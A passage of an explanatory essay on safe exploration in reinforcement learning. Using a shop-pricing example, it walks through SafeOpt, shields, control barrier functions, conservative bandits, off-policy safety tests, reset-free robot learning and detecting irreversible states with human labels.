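3. Mark the safe actions that could be the best, meaning those whose upper bound is at least as high as the highest lower bound in the set.
4. Mark the safe actions that could widen the set, meaning those that would certify a new action if their reward turned out to equal their upper bound.
5. Try the marked action with the widest interval.

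If the shop tries $14.75 and finds that it earns at least $305, the safe set extends another (305 − 280)/20 = $1.25, to $16. In the optimistic case from earlier, a price of $16 earns $336 a day.

Step 4 is there because certifying a good action may require trying mediocre ones first. Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a simpler method that always picks the safe action with the highest upper bound. The simpler method sometimes got stuck because it ignored poor actions at the edge of the safe set, even when trying them would have certified better ones beyond it. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) points out, however, that SafeOpt widens the set in every direction, even toward actions that the data already show to be poor. The shop might spend weeks testing $13.25 when lower prices clearly earn less. The paper's alternative widens the set only toward actions that could still be the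 best.

With probability at least 1 − δ, SafeOpt never picks an action whose reward is below the threshold, and after a finite number of rounds it finds an action whose reward is within ε of the best it could safely reach. Because δ covers the whole run, the risk doesn't build up from round to round as it did in the first section. If δ is 1%, the chance of ever choosing an unsafe price is at most 1%, however many rounds there are.

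This holds only if f doesn't change. SafeOpt never removes an action from the safe set, and *Safety and optimality in learning-based control at low computational cost* (2025) uses the same rule in a faster algorithm. A price certified last year therefore stays certified even after customers' tastes change. Time-varying versions of SafeOpt are meant to fix this.

Sui and colleagues tested SafeOpt on recorded data from 351 electrical stimulations of rats with spinal cord injuries. They aimed to find electrode settings that produced strong muscle activity while avoiding settings with weak or harmful effects. A standard bandit algorithm soon chose unsafe settings, while SafeOpt safely explored a large part of the reachable set.

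"Safe" here refers to the expected reward of each action. SafeOpt doesn't let a good action make up for a bad one, but an action it certifies as safe can still turn out badly on a given day. For the rats, much of this noise is variation in a measurement, while for the shop it is variation in how much money it makes. If each of the shop's 100 visitors independently has a 30% chance of buying, it loses money on about three days in ten even at $14.

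The noise also makes certification slow. Under the same assumption, daily earnings have a standard deviation of about $46, so the shop needs about 336 days of sales to estimate the average to within $5 with 95% confidence. It may already have that many days of records at $14. If the true average at $14.75 is $313.50 a day, showing that it is at least $305 takes about another 130 days, though sales at nearby prices can shorten this a little.

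### Shields and control barrier functions

In an MDP, unlike in a bandit problem, today's action can make tomorrow more dangerous. A car ten metres from a wall at motorway speed has not crashed, but no action can now prevent it from crashing. To certify an action, the agent must therefore know that a safe action will still be available afterwards.

A shield is a filter between the agent and the world that blocks actions that could lead to failure. The designer supplies a finite model that lists every state that could follow each action in each state. A computer marks the failure states as lost, then marks any state in which every action could lead to a lost state, and repeats this step until it finds no more. In each remaining state, at least one action is certain to avoid the lost states, and the shield allows only such actions. If the agent reaches the thin ice from the first section, the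 shield blocks the crossing because a fall is possible, and the agent walks around the ice.

The model needs no probabilities or rewards, so it is simpler than a full MDP. But it must include every possible outcome, because the shield cannot block a danger that the designer left out. The designer must also avoid listing too many outcomes, since including every conceivable accident may mean that every state counts as unsafe.

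Control barrier functions do a similar job for machines whose state varies continuously, such as cars and drones. The designer chooses a function b(x) that is positive in safe states, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. Every action must then satisfy the barrier inequality

db/dt ≥ −α × b(x),

where α is a positive constant. The closer the system is to the boundary, the more slowly b may fall, and at the boundary it may not fall at all. It follows that b(t) ≥ b(0) × e^(−αt), so a system that starts in the safe region never leaves it.

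To check the inequality, the designer needs the equation of motion, usually in the form dx/dt = F(x) + G(x)u, where u is the action. The inequality becomes

∇b(x) · (F(x) + G(x)u) ≥ −α × b(x).

Since u appears only linearly, a computer can quickly find the permitted action that is closest to the one the agent proposed.

For a shop that makes one decision a day, the equivalent rule is b(tomorrow) ≥ (1 − α) × b(today). Suppose the owner wants to keep at least $5,000 in cash, so b is the cash above $5,000, and α = 0.1. With $20,000 in cash, b is $15,000, and the shop may lose at most $1,500 in a day. On a day without sales, it loses $280 in fixed costs plus $4 per item ordered. The rule therefore allows an order of up to 305 items and blocks the 4,560-item order that nearly bankrupted the shop in the previous section. With $10,000 in cash, the largest permitted order is 55 items.

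Below $7,800, the rule permits a daily loss of less than $280, but a day without sales costs the shop $280 even if it orders nothing, so no action is certain to satisfy the inequality. The barrier is valid only if the owner can prove that a permitted action always exists, perhaps because a contract guarantees enough income to cover the fixed costs. Finding a valid barrier function is often the hardest part of the method.

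Prajapat, Köhler and colleagues (2025), in *Safe and Near-Optimal Control with Online Dynamics Learning*, note that shields and barriers can sometimes keep an agent safe without resets, but that the learning algorithm usually loses its guarantee of good performance. For instance, if a cautious model wrongly blocks the best action, the agent can never try it.

When nobody can write down a suitable model, a designer may be able to train a substitute. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues first train a safety policy in a simulator that can restart from any state, along with an estimate of how close that policy will come to failure at the worst moment ahead. The agent then explores toward its goals, and the safety policy takes over when the estimated danger is too high. Because the estimate uses the worst moment instead of a sum over all moments, safe moments cannot offset a dangerous one. The method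 greatly reduced the number of mistakes on a simulated drone and a simulated cart balancing a pole, where even doing nothing leads to failure, but it has no formal guarantee.

### Learning how the world works from inside the safe set

Shields and barriers rely on a model supplied in advance, whereas recent methods learn it during operation. *Safe Guaranteed Exploration for Non-linear Systems* (2024) applies SafeOpt's rule to moving systems by visiting only states that the agent can safely reach and return from, and it needs no resets. But Prajapat and colleagues point out that the method requires exact knowledge of how the system moves, and that the agent learns only where the hazards are.

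Prajapat and colleagues reverse this. Their agent knows the limits it must respect but not how its actions move the system. It starts in a small region where a known controller can keep it safe indefinitely, and it uses Gaussian processes to track every model of the motion that is consistent with the data. It then looks for a plan that meets two conditions:

- Under every such model, the plan respects all the limits and ends in the safe region.
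- Under at least one of them, the plan passes through a state where the outcome is still very uncertain.

The agent learns something whichever model is right. If the system moves as predicted, the agent reaches the uncertain state and takes a measurement there. If the system ends up far from the predicted path, the model was wrong somewhere along the way, and the agent has data from that point. It can then replan from wherever it is, since it always keeps a safe route home but doesn't have to take it. It stops exploring once the guaranteed reward of its best safe plan is close to the highest reward any remaining plan could achieve.

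They prove that, with a probability chosen in advance, the agent never breaks a limit, finishes exploring in bounded time and ends up with a nearly optimal policy, all without resets. They say no earlier method combined these properties. In simulated car racing and drone flight, with ten runs each, the agent had about a tenth of the regret of one that explored first and pursued reward afterwards.

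The performance guarantee covers only plans of a fixed length, and it can require a lot of data for long plans. In the proof, a small error in the model can grow by a factor L at every step. With L = 1.1, an error of 0.001 per step could add up to more than 1 after 50 steps.

Planning for every consistent model is also usually too hard to compute exactly. Vignola, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning*, instead draw M models at random and require the policy to meet the cost limit, with a margin, in all of them. If M is large enough, at least one sample is probably close to the truth, so a policy that is safe in every sample is also safe in reality. The proof requires

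M ≥ log δ / log(1 − exp(−n × (B²/2 + φ))),

where n is the number of state variables, B limits how far the truth can be from the initial model, and φ grows as the samples have to come closer to the truth. With n = 4, B = 3 and δ = 5%, M is about 197 million even if φ is zero. Vignola and colleagues acknowledge that the bound can be large and report that far fewer samples work in practice.

In two simulated balancing tasks, their method stayed within its limit in every episode, while a version that checked only the average model did not. They also tested it on a real remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind a tyre. The car started with a model trained on recorded drives, and the limit applied to the energy it lost in collisions. Over three runs, the method improved on its initial policy and stayed within the limit, while the version that checked only the average model lost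 more energy in collisions.

*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) starts from a cautious policy that is safe under every plausible model. Before each action, the agent adds the cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the cost of taking that action and then following the cautious policy. If the total reaches the limit, the cautious policy takes over. Suppose the shop may lose $500 in a quarter and has already lost $300. If charging a new price today and the cautious price of $14 for the rest of the quarter could lose another $250, the agent charges $14 today.

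The agent practises in a learned simulation that ends whenever the cautious policy would take over. The agent then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would go on to earn, so it learns to look for better routes that stay clear of the safety limit. Wendl and colleagues prove that regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the agent also performs reasonably well during learning. Their race car started with a policy from a simulator and had to get past three tyres. After training, it earned about twice the initial policy's reward, and stayed within its safety limit throughout all five runs.

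Both methods worked on real race cars, but under easier conditions than the shop's. Both learn in episodes, so the car has to return to a starting position between attempts. Both also limit expected cost, the measure rejected at the start of this section. Their proofs rely on well-calibrated models, but the cars used groups of neural networks whose calibration nobody had proved. The method that needs no resets and protects every state has so far run only in simulation.

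### What the certificate depends on

The main objection to all these methods is that a certificate guarantees safety only if its assumptions hold. The shop certified $14.75 by assuming that earnings change by at most $20 per dollar of price. In the pessimistic case from the first section, a price of $14 earns $300 and a price of $16 earns $240, a drop of $30 per dollar. If earnings fall evenly between the two, $14.75 earns $277.50, and the shop loses money at a price that SafeOpt certified as safe.

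The owner could cautiously set L at $60, which shrinks the certified range to within $0.25 of $14. But Fiedler and colleagues point out that the agent can't find the right L by experiment, because those experiments would also have to be safe. Demand may also drop suddenly at a round price such as $15, and then no modest value of L is correct.

The confidence intervals have a similar problem. The original proof uses

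β = 2B + 300 × γ × log³(t/δ),

where B limits how complicated f can be, γ measures how much the data could reveal and t is the round. In round 10, with δ = 5% and γ = 1, √β is more than 200. An interval of 200 standard deviations either side of the estimate would certify almost nothing, so programmers have used 2, 3 or 4 instead. Fiedler and colleagues write that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used a shortcut of this kind, which cancels the guarantee.

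In a test of the shortcut, SafeOpt ran with intervals of two standard deviations and a suitable L on a function that it should have handled well. It chose an unsafe action in 2,862 of 10,000 runs. If a method stays safe in simulations, that is therefore weak evidence for its guarantee unless the simulations used the intervals from the proof.

One reply is to use newer formulas, which produce valid intervals that are often not much wider than those from the shortcuts. These formulas still require a value for B, which is very hard to work out from practical knowledge, so Fiedler and colleagues also propose an algorithm whose safety relies on L instead. In their experiments, it was safe and outperformed the leading alternative on several kinds of function.

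*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) adapts SafeOpt to tune drone controllers without L, and *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) also certifies actions from the Gaussian process alone. Safety in both methods therefore depends entirely on the statistical model. Using L is probably better for the shop, because an owner can at least form an opinion about how many dollars of earnings a one-dollar price rise might cost.

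Another reply is to choose cautious values and accept slower learning. *Safely Learning Controlled Stochastic Dynamics* (Brogat-Motte, Rudi and Bonalli, 2025) shows how much this can limit learning. Its method starts from one control known to be safe and learns how a randomly disturbed system moves, how likely each control is to keep it safe, and how likely each is to end where a reset is possible. One simulation ran for 1,000 rounds and required at least a 90% chance of being safe at each moment. The agent explored so little that its predictions of safety across all controls had a mean squared error of 0.70. Guessing 50% every time would have given an error of at most 0.25. With no safety requirement, the error was 0.002. The large error may be harmless, since models of this kind tend to predict near-zero safety far from their data, but it means that the agent treated many safe controls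 as unsafe.

Even with the right assumptions, an agent that takes only certified actions never finds a good option if unsafe options separate it from the ones known to be safe. Suppose the shop could sell its item as a luxury gift at $30 to 16 visitors a day, earning $416. At $20, the item is too expensive for everyday customers and too cheap to look like a luxury, so only ten people buy it and the shop earns $160. SafeOpt would never try $30. Sui and colleagues show that no algorithm working from the same information could certify it. Their guarantee therefore compares SafeOpt only with the best action it could safely reach. Prajapat and colleagues and Vignola and colleagues similarly limit their guarantees to policies connected to the starting point by a continuous path of safe policies.

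A smaller safety margin can sometimes close such a gap, as Vignola and colleagues note. *Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (2020) offers a more general solution, which is to start with enough safe actions to locate the other safe regions. If the safety constraint is linear, the number of starting actions needs to grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. But this works only if a simple rule describes the whole range. Sales at prices around $14 are weak evidence about the luxury market, so the shop would need some other reason to believe $30 is safe.

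A firm with thin margins also has trouble finding a safe starting point. Even if the shop knew that $14 earns $300, it could certify only prices within $1 of that price. If it has only 80 visitors a day, as in the previous section, $14 earns $240 and SafeOpt has no safe price to start from. The owner could lower the threshold to $230, which would certify prices within $0.50 of $14. But "safe" would then include losing $50 a day, and at that rate the shop's cash would last 400 days.

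## Staying close to current practice

The shop's owner may not know how quickly earnings change with price, but does know that charging $14 has kept the shop open. Most working businesses also have a policy that is tolerable, even if it isn't the best. Researchers call this the baseline policy. It is already in use, and the owner knows its performance well enough to fall back on it. The agent should depart from the baseline only when the evidence shows that it will do no worse, or when past earnings can cover the loss if it does worse.

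### Conservative bandits

In *Conservative Bandits*, Wu, Shariff and colleagues (2016) imagine a company, Zonlex, that wants a bandit algorithm to choose its website's content. Zonlex can't afford to lose more than 10% of its revenue at any point, but standard bandit algorithms experiment wildly at first.

Their solution is to limit the total shortfall. Let μ₀ be the baseline's average reward per round, and let m₁, m₂ and so on be the average rewards of the options the agent chooses. In every round t, the agent must satisfy

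m₁ + m₂ + … + m_t ≥ (1 − α) × μ₀ × t.

The owner chooses α, the fraction of the baseline's reward that the agent may give up. The agent's budget is the left side minus the right side. Each round that uses the baseline adds α × μ₀ to the budget, and bad options reduce it.

The shop earns $300 a day at $14 and needs $280 to break even, so α can be at most 20/300 = 1/15 if the shop is to break even on average. Each day at $14 adds $20 to the budget. An untried option might earn nothing, which would use $280 of the budget. The budget covers that after 14 days, so the shop can first try the option on day 15. With α = 0.3, the shop only has to average $210 a day and can try the option on day 4. But if it averages $210, it loses $70 a day, and its $20,000 in cash would last about 286 days.

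A conservative bandit can reach options that SafeOpt can't, such as the luxury price of $30. It can skip the loss-making prices in between and try $30 on day 15, since its budget covers a day without sales. It needs no assumption about how results at similar prices compare.

The algorithm, Conservative UCB, repeats these steps.

1. Calculate a confidence interval for each option's average reward, using zero as the lowest possible value.
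2. Propose the option whose interval has the highest upper end.
3. Estimate the budget after taking that option, counting every past and proposed choice at the lower end of its interval.
4. Take the option if this budget is at least zero. Otherwise, use the baseline.

Good results at $16 raise the lower end of its interval, and step 3 also applies the new figure to earlier days at $16. Once the lower end passes $280, each day at $16 adds to the budget. If $16 really earns $240 a day, each day at that price takes $40 out of the budget, and two days at $14 put it back.

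With K options to explore over n rounds, and rewards scaled to lie between 0 and 1, regret is at most of order

√(nKL) + KL/(αμ₀),

where L grows only with the logarithm of n. An ordinary UCB algorithm already pays the first term, so the second is the price of protecting the baseline. Halving α doubles that price. Wu and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case. They also consider saving up a large budget first and then exploring freely, but this multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ₀) instead of adding to it.

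*Conservative Dueling Bandits* (2026) measures the reward lost to the constraint in simulations where the agent learns only which of two options someone prefers. Its conservative algorithms never broke the constraint, and they lost the most reward when α was small and there were many options. With α of at least 0.05, or with only ten options, one of these algorithms matched or beat its unconstrained counterpart. The shop's α of 1/15 is above 0.05, but each simulation ran for 10,000 rounds, which would take the shop 27 years at one price a day.

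Wu and colleagues start the budget at zero, which ignores the shop's savings. An owner willing to risk $1,000 could start it at that amount, so the agent could afford three days without sales immediately. *Three Worlds for the Price of a Logarithm* (2026) similarly limits the total expected loss against the baseline to an amount that grows only logarithmically, rather than to a fraction of earnings. Its baseline already takes every option some of the time, so even ordinary business produces useful evidence, whereas a shop that always charges $14 gets no evidence about other prices.

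### What the budget leaves out

The budget, like a limit on expected harm, applies only to averages, so bad luck can still bankrupt the shop. *A One-Size-Fits-All Solution to Conservative Bandit Problems* (2020) applies the limit to the rewards the agent actually receives, which suits investors and hospitals that can't tolerate larger losses. But it assumes that the baseline gives a known, constant reward, while the shop's earnings at $14 vary from day to day.

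High earnings on some days can also offset low earnings on others. *Multi-Agent Stage-wise Conservative Linear Bandits* (2025) and *Multi-Task Representation Learning for Conservative Linear Bandits* (2026) rule this out by requiring the average reward to stay close to the baseline's in every round. However much it has already earned, the agent needs good evidence that a price earns at least $280 before trying it. SafeOpt has the same problem. Both papers assume that rewards depend linearly on an option's features, so results for one option provide evidence about others.

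The most serious difficulty arises when actions have lasting effects. *Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) warns that leaving the baseline may take the agent to states where recovery is hard even for the baseline. The baseline is therefore a safe fallback only if the agent can return to the conditions in which it worked. Suppose a few days at $16 drive away a tenth of the shop's customers for good. Going back to $14 then earns $270, which shrinks the budget by $10 a day instead of rebuilding it.

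### Testing a policy on old records

A more cautious agent evaluates a new policy before using it at all. It can do this with records of past decisions, as long as the old policy sometimes took the actions that the new one would take. The standard method is importance weighting, which estimates the new policy's value as the average over all records of

(probability that the new policy takes the action / probability that the old policy took it) × reward.

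Suppose that on each of 100 days the shop had a 10% chance of charging $16 and otherwise charged $14. To estimate the average daily earnings from always charging $16, the agent multiplies earnings by 10 on the $16 days and by zero on the $14 days, then divides the total by 100. If there were ten $16 days and they earned an average of $336, the estimate is $336. With the same average, the estimate would be $437 if chance had produced 13 such days and $235 if it had produced seven.

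*Asymptotically Unbiased Off-Policy Policy Evaluation when Reusing Old Data in Nonstationary Environments* (Liu, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) traces this high variance to the size of the weights. The weight of a sequence is the product of the weights at each step. If a new policy requires five actions in a row, each of which the old policy took only a tenth of the time, a matching sequence has a weight of 100,000.

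*High Confidence Policy Improvement* (Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, 2015) uses such estimates to decide when to change policy. The user chooses a performance floor and a probability δ, and the algorithm has at most probability δ of returning a policy that performs below the floor. If the floor is the baseline's performance, the agent switches only when a lower bound on the new policy's value exceeds the baseline's.

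With few records, that bound can be very loose. A simple valid version, from Hoeffding's inequality, is

lower bound = estimate − R × √(log(1/δ) / (2n)),

where n is the number of records and R is the largest possible weighted reward. If the shop can never earn more than $600 in a day, R is $6,000. With 100 days and δ = 5%, the agent must subtract $734 from its estimate of $336, so the bound is useless. Because the subtraction shrinks only with the square root of n, getting it down to $20 would take about 369 years.

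The agent can get a much tighter bound by accepting an approximation. Weighted importance sampling divides by the total of the weights, which in this example gives the plain average of the $16 days, however many there were. If earnings on those ten days have a standard deviation of $54, a t-test subtracts about $31, leaving a bound of $305, so the shop switches. But a t-test assumes that the average roughly follows a bell curve, and ten days are too few to confirm that, so the 5% is only approximate. *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) describes two forms of high-confidence policy improvement, one with strict intervals and one with a t-test.

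In 2019, Thomas and other researchers extended the idea to Seldonian algorithms, which can enforce other measurable limits, such as limits on harm or unfairness. If g measures how far a policy exceeds its limit, a Seldonian algorithm must return a policy with g ≤ 0 with probability at least 1 − δ. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) explains that the algorithm splits its data in two, picks a candidate policy using one part and tests it on the other. If the candidate fails the test, the algorithm can return "No Solution Found".

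The split matters because the best-looking candidate often looks good by luck. If an agent runs independent tests on 20 prices that are no better than $14, and each has a 5% chance of passing, at least one will pass about 64% of the time. If the agent instead picks one of those prices and tests only that one on fresh data, the chance of a lucky pass stays at 5%.

The agent can adopt the parts of a new policy that its data support and keep the baseline elsewhere. *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes SPIBB, an algorithm that keeps the baseline for any combination of state and action with too few records. If the shop had few records from the week before Christmas, it could keep charging $14 that week and change its price on ordinary weekdays. The method in *Policy Learning with Abstention* also uses the baseline where the better choice is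 uncertain. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it chose a policy worse than the baseline at most 5% of the time.

Risk accumulates over repeated changes, as described in the first section. Thomas (2017), in *Errata for “High Confidence Policy Improvement”, ICML 2015*, corrects the bound on the chance of at least one bad change in k rounds to kδ. At δ = 5%, the bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds and no longer guarantees anything. *TAME* (2026) points out that small losses can also build up when an agent has several goals and compares each change only with the latest accepted policy. If each new price raises profit but loses the shop 1% of its regular customers, the shop will have lost 18% of them after 20 changes.

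### Forecasting a policy's value under drift

All these tests use past performance to predict future performance. Suppose the current price of $14 earned a steady $300 a day over the past year, while a new price would have averaged $320 a day, with earnings falling from $360 to $280. A test that compares averages would favour the new price, even though it would have been earning less than the current price by the end of the year.

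Chandak, Jordan and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs*, address this with an algorithm called SPIN. They show that assuming the environment changes slowly isn't enough. With a discount factor of 0.99 and rewards of at most 1, a change of 0.001 in the transition probabilities can shift a policy's value by almost 10 from one episode to the next, when the maximum is 100. They therefore assume instead that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend.

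1. Run the current policy for a few episodes and divide the records into training and test data.
2. Use importance weighting to estimate what a candidate policy would have earned in each past episode.
3. Fit a curve to these estimates and extend it to the coming episodes.
4. Measure the uncertainty with a "wild bootstrap", which randomly flips the signs of the curve's errors, refits it and repeats this hundreds of times.
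5. Choose the candidate with the highest lower bound on the training data.
6. Adopt it only if, on the test data, its lower bound exceeds the upper bound of the current policy's forecast. Otherwise, keep the current policy and collect more data.

SPIN was tested on a simulated recommender system, in which a user's interests changed with the seasons, and on a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, whose response to insulin varied over time. The starting policy was nearly optimal for the initial conditions, as a doctor's first prescription might be. The target was a failure rate of 5%. For the recommender, the table shows how often, as a percentage, each method used a policy worse than the starting one.

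| Method | No drift | Speed 1 | Speed 2 | Speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 0.0 | 4.7 | 6.4 | 6.6 |
| Safety test without a forecast | 0.0 | 19.8 | 15.3 | 11.9 |
| Forecast without a safety test | 9.4 | 37.6 | 40.2 | 38.6 |

The safety test without a forecast failed most often under the slowest drift. Faster drift made its estimates noisier, so it changed the policy less often. SPIN also improved on the starting policy more than this test did whenever there was drift, but less when there was none. In the diabetes simulation, the two methods with safety tests made similar improvements, but only SPIN kept its failure rate near 5%.

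SPIN slightly missed its target when drift was faster. Its guarantee holds only as the number of episodes grows without limit, and it saves data by reusing test records, which weakens the test. Its assumptions also exclude abrupt drift and drift caused by the agent's own actions. NeurIPS (2020) accepted the paper and published its reviews, in which one reviewer wondered how many real problems change smoothly enough and how much data the method needs before it is safe.

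Later work relaxes some of these limits. *Off-Policy Evaluation for Action-Dependent Non-Stationary Environments* (Chandak, Shankar and colleagues, 2023) allows the agent's actions to cause drift, as when customers learn from repeated discounts to wait for the next one. It assumes instead that the rule governing how conditions change stays fixed. Liu, Chandak and colleagues use old records to predict rewards and a small amount of recent data to correct the predictions, but their method requires knowing when conditions changed.

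Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025) found in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity* that the forecasting method behind SPIN does poorly with limited data. Their alternative uses recurring patterns, so a forecast for next December draws mainly on last December. On records from a video app, its policy had an estimated score of 1.67, compared with 1.39 for the forecasting method. The scores varied widely between the ten runs, with standard deviations of about 0.6. The method is designed for accuracy and does not certify that a change is safe.

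*InvEvolve* (Huang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) is the closest work to the shop's situation. It trains a language model to write rules for ordering stock and replays each rule on past demand, which works because a shop's orders don't usually change how many people want the item. The agent adopts a rule only if the lower bound on its savings over a reference rule is at least ξ, an allowance for drift between the replayed period and the coming one.

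In 30 simulated cases, the model was given 100 days of demand and managed the next 30. It beat the best of five standard rules in 25 cases, and its success rate on real retail data was 67%. The formal bound is still loose at this scale. With 100 replays, 125 comparisons between rules and δ = 5%, the agent must subtract 41% of the largest possible difference between two rules. Huang and colleagues use a practical adjustment for short records in their experiments, so their results support the rules more than the guarantee.

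### When the baseline is poor or getting worse

One objection to this approach is that it protects the business's current policy even if it is bad. The objection is fairly weak when the baseline is poor but stable, because a worse baseline is easier to beat, provided the agent has the budget or the records to evaluate something better. The number of days needed to detect an improvement falls with the square of its size, so a price that earns $36 a day more takes about a sixteenth as long to confirm as one that earns $9 more.

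The owner also doesn't need to know exactly how good the baseline is. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (2016) argues that a company usually has plenty of data on its own strategy. For a new business that lacks such data, *Contextual Combinatorial Conservative Bandits* (2019) compares a low estimate of the agent's earnings with a high estimate of the baseline's. Wu and colleagues show that learning the baseline's value along the way doesn't change the order of regret. But Cheng (2026) points out in *Reserve-Aware Contrast Certificates for Conservative Bandits with Uncertain Baselines* that separate estimates can count the same uncertainty twice. Cheng's method estimates the difference directly and falls back on the baseline much less often.

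A decaying baseline is harder to deal with. SPIN forecasts the performance of both the current policy and the candidate, so the candidate doesn't have to meet a standard that the current policy no longer can. Huang and colleagues' method lets the owner choose a new reference rule each period. Both methods help the agent abandon a failing policy, but they only compare one policy with another. For example, if falling demand has cut the shop's daily earnings at a price of $14 to $270, a new price that earns $275 passes the test even though the shop still loses $5 a day.

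The owner could instead use Thomas and colleagues' method, a Seldonian algorithm, with a fixed floor of $280. If no price clearly earns that much, the algorithm returns "No Solution Found", which counts as safe under its definition. This is reasonable for a medical trial that doesn't have to start, but the shop has to charge something tomorrow, even if every known price loses money.

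## Undoing mistakes, and asking for help when they cannot be undone

An agent that has to act every day will sometimes make a mistake, however carefully it chooses, and it then matters whether it can get back to where it was. A robot that learns by trial and error needs someone to put everything back after each attempt, and that person's time is expensive, so robotics researchers teach robots to undo their own mistakes. If a mistake can't be undone, the agent needs help from a person, preferably before it acts.

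### Teaching a robot to put things back

The usual method trains two policies. The forward policy attempts the task, such as closing a door, and the backward policy tries to restore the starting state by opening it again. The robot alternates between them, so each attempt sets up the next. Leave No Trace, a method from 2017, also uses the backward policy as a safety check. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (Meinert, Gawlikowski and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method estimates how well the backward policy would do from the next state and avoids moves the robot probably couldn't undo alone. If the robot still fails to return, it asks a person for a reset.

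Later methods differ mainly in where the backward policy sends the robot and when it takes over. Some send the robot to states it has rarely visited, others to states from human demonstrations. *Intelligent Switching in Reset-Free RL* (Patil, Rajendran and colleagues, 2024) switches between the forward and backward policies once the robot is confident of reaching its current goal, so it spends less time practising what it can already do.

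Sharma, Xu and colleagues (2021), in *Autonomous Reinforcement Learning*, built a benchmark called EARL to test such methods on six simulated robot tasks. Before that, they ran a standard algorithm on two simpler simulations, a running cheetah and a swimming fish, and reduced resets from one every 1,000 steps to one every 200,000. Performance fell sharply in both. The cheetah did worse because the algorithm estimates each state's value from its estimate for the next state, and learning becomes unstable when that chain gets very long. Cutting the chain every 1,000 steps fixed the problem for the cheetah but not for the fish, which had to reach a target and then get away from it before it could practise again.

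In EARL itself, the robot gets a reset only every 100,000 to 400,000 steps. The table shows the final policies' scores on three of the tasks, where 1 is perfect.

| Method | Moving a mug | Closing a door | Inserting a peg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard algorithm, rare resets | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Forward and backward policies | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Backward policy seeks new states | 0.96 | 0.54 | 0.00 |
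| Backward policy sets gradually harder starts | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.02 |
| Standard algorithm, frequent resets | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A backward policy could replace resets for the mug and the door, but not for the peg. Sharma and colleagues suggest that resets keep a robot near the states that matter, and that without them it wanders off. But wandering also makes the policy less dependent on where the robot starts. When the mug task began from random positions, the policy trained with frequent resets lost 37.4% of its performance, while two policies trained without them lost 2% and 14.3%.

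These scores suit a robot that practises before it starts work. The shop has no practice period, so what it earns while learning matters too. During learning, the standard algorithm with rare resets averaged a reward of 0.012 per step on the mug task, compared with 0.005 for forward and backward policies, partly because a robot receives no reward while it undoes its work. Similarly, a shop that discounts heavily for a month to win back customers earns little during that month.

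### One life, but no way to lose it

Chen, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *You Only Live Once*, study what they call single-life reinforcement learning. The agent must complete a task once, in one long trial with no resets or human help. Their example is a rescue robot that must fetch something from a building it knew before the building collapsed.

The robot in this position has plenty of old data, but its estimates of which actions are worth taking are unreliable in states it has never seen. If it continues its earlier training, it can drift for a very long time. Chen and colleagues' method, QWALE, trains a classifier to tell old states from current ones, giving more weight to old states that were close to success. The robot earns extra reward whenever the classifier labels its current state as one of those successful old states, which draws it back toward familiar states and then toward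 the goal. In four simulated settings with ten trials each, QWALE finished the task in 35 of 40 trials, while continued training finished it in 19.

The robot has a single life in the sense that nobody restarts it, but Chen and colleagues assume that it can recover from any mistake. They even used a modified cheetah that could, with difficulty, get up after flipping over.

By 2026, researchers were running systems of this kind on real robots for hours at a time. *Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues that restoring an arbitrary scene can be harder than the original task, so a robot that could do it would already have many of the skills it was meant to learn. Their robot leaves the scene as it is and practises another task. An AI model that can interpret images checks which tasks from a fixed list are possible in the current scene, gives priority to those the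 robot has recently failed, and judges the result by comparing photographs from before and after. The success rate across eight tasks rose from 55% to 71.9%. In one six-hour run of 456 attempts, people still had to rearrange the scene 30 times, or once every 12 minutes on average.

In *UniIntervene++*, Lin, Deng and colleagues (2026) try to replace the operator who watches a robot learn and takes over when it struggles. Their automated helper learns when to leave the robot alone, when to steer it toward a demonstrated path and when to run a programmed routine. It also regularly makes the robot work unaided to measure the robot's improvement. A person can still take over for safety. Over five tasks, the average human intervention rate was 0.77%, compared with 54% for an existing method that relied on an operator, and the success rate rose from about 84% to 90%.

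Reset-free learning now needs much less human help, but it still needs some. Meinert and colleagues list ten properties they want in an agent that learns throughout one uninterrupted life, and they know of no published evaluation in which one agent showed all ten. *UniIntervene* (2026) criticizes methods that teach recovery for usually tracking whether the robot can get back, not whether it is on a productive path. This criticism matters more for the shop, because it can always go back to charging $14, but that is no help if $14 has started to lose money.

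### Finding the point of no return

A robot arm that pushes a mug off the table can't pick it up again. The agent must learn which states are irreversible before it can avoid them, and it may not notice when it enters one. Having a person label every state as reversible or irreversible could take millions of labels.

In 2022, Xie, Tajwar and colleagues, in *When to Ask for Help*, proposed a much cheaper way. If the agent cannot recover from a state, it cannot recover from any state that follows, at least until someone resets it. If it can recover from a state, it could also have recovered from every state before. Each run therefore has at most one point of no return, and a binary search can find it:

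1. Ask a person whether the state halfway through the run was reversible.
2. If it was, label the first half reversible and search the second half.
3. If it wasn't, label the second half irreversible and search the first half.
4. Repeat until no unlabelled states remain.

A run of 100,000 steps needs about 17 labels instead of 100,000. As the agent learns to avoid trouble, its runs become longer and fewer, so it needs fewer labels per step.

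The agent uses the labels to train a classifier that estimates whether a state is reversible. To discourage the agent from entering irreversible states, the method values them as if every later step would earn less than the worst ordinary reward. The agent calls for help when the estimated chance that its current state is reversible falls below 50%, so nobody has to watch it in the meantime.

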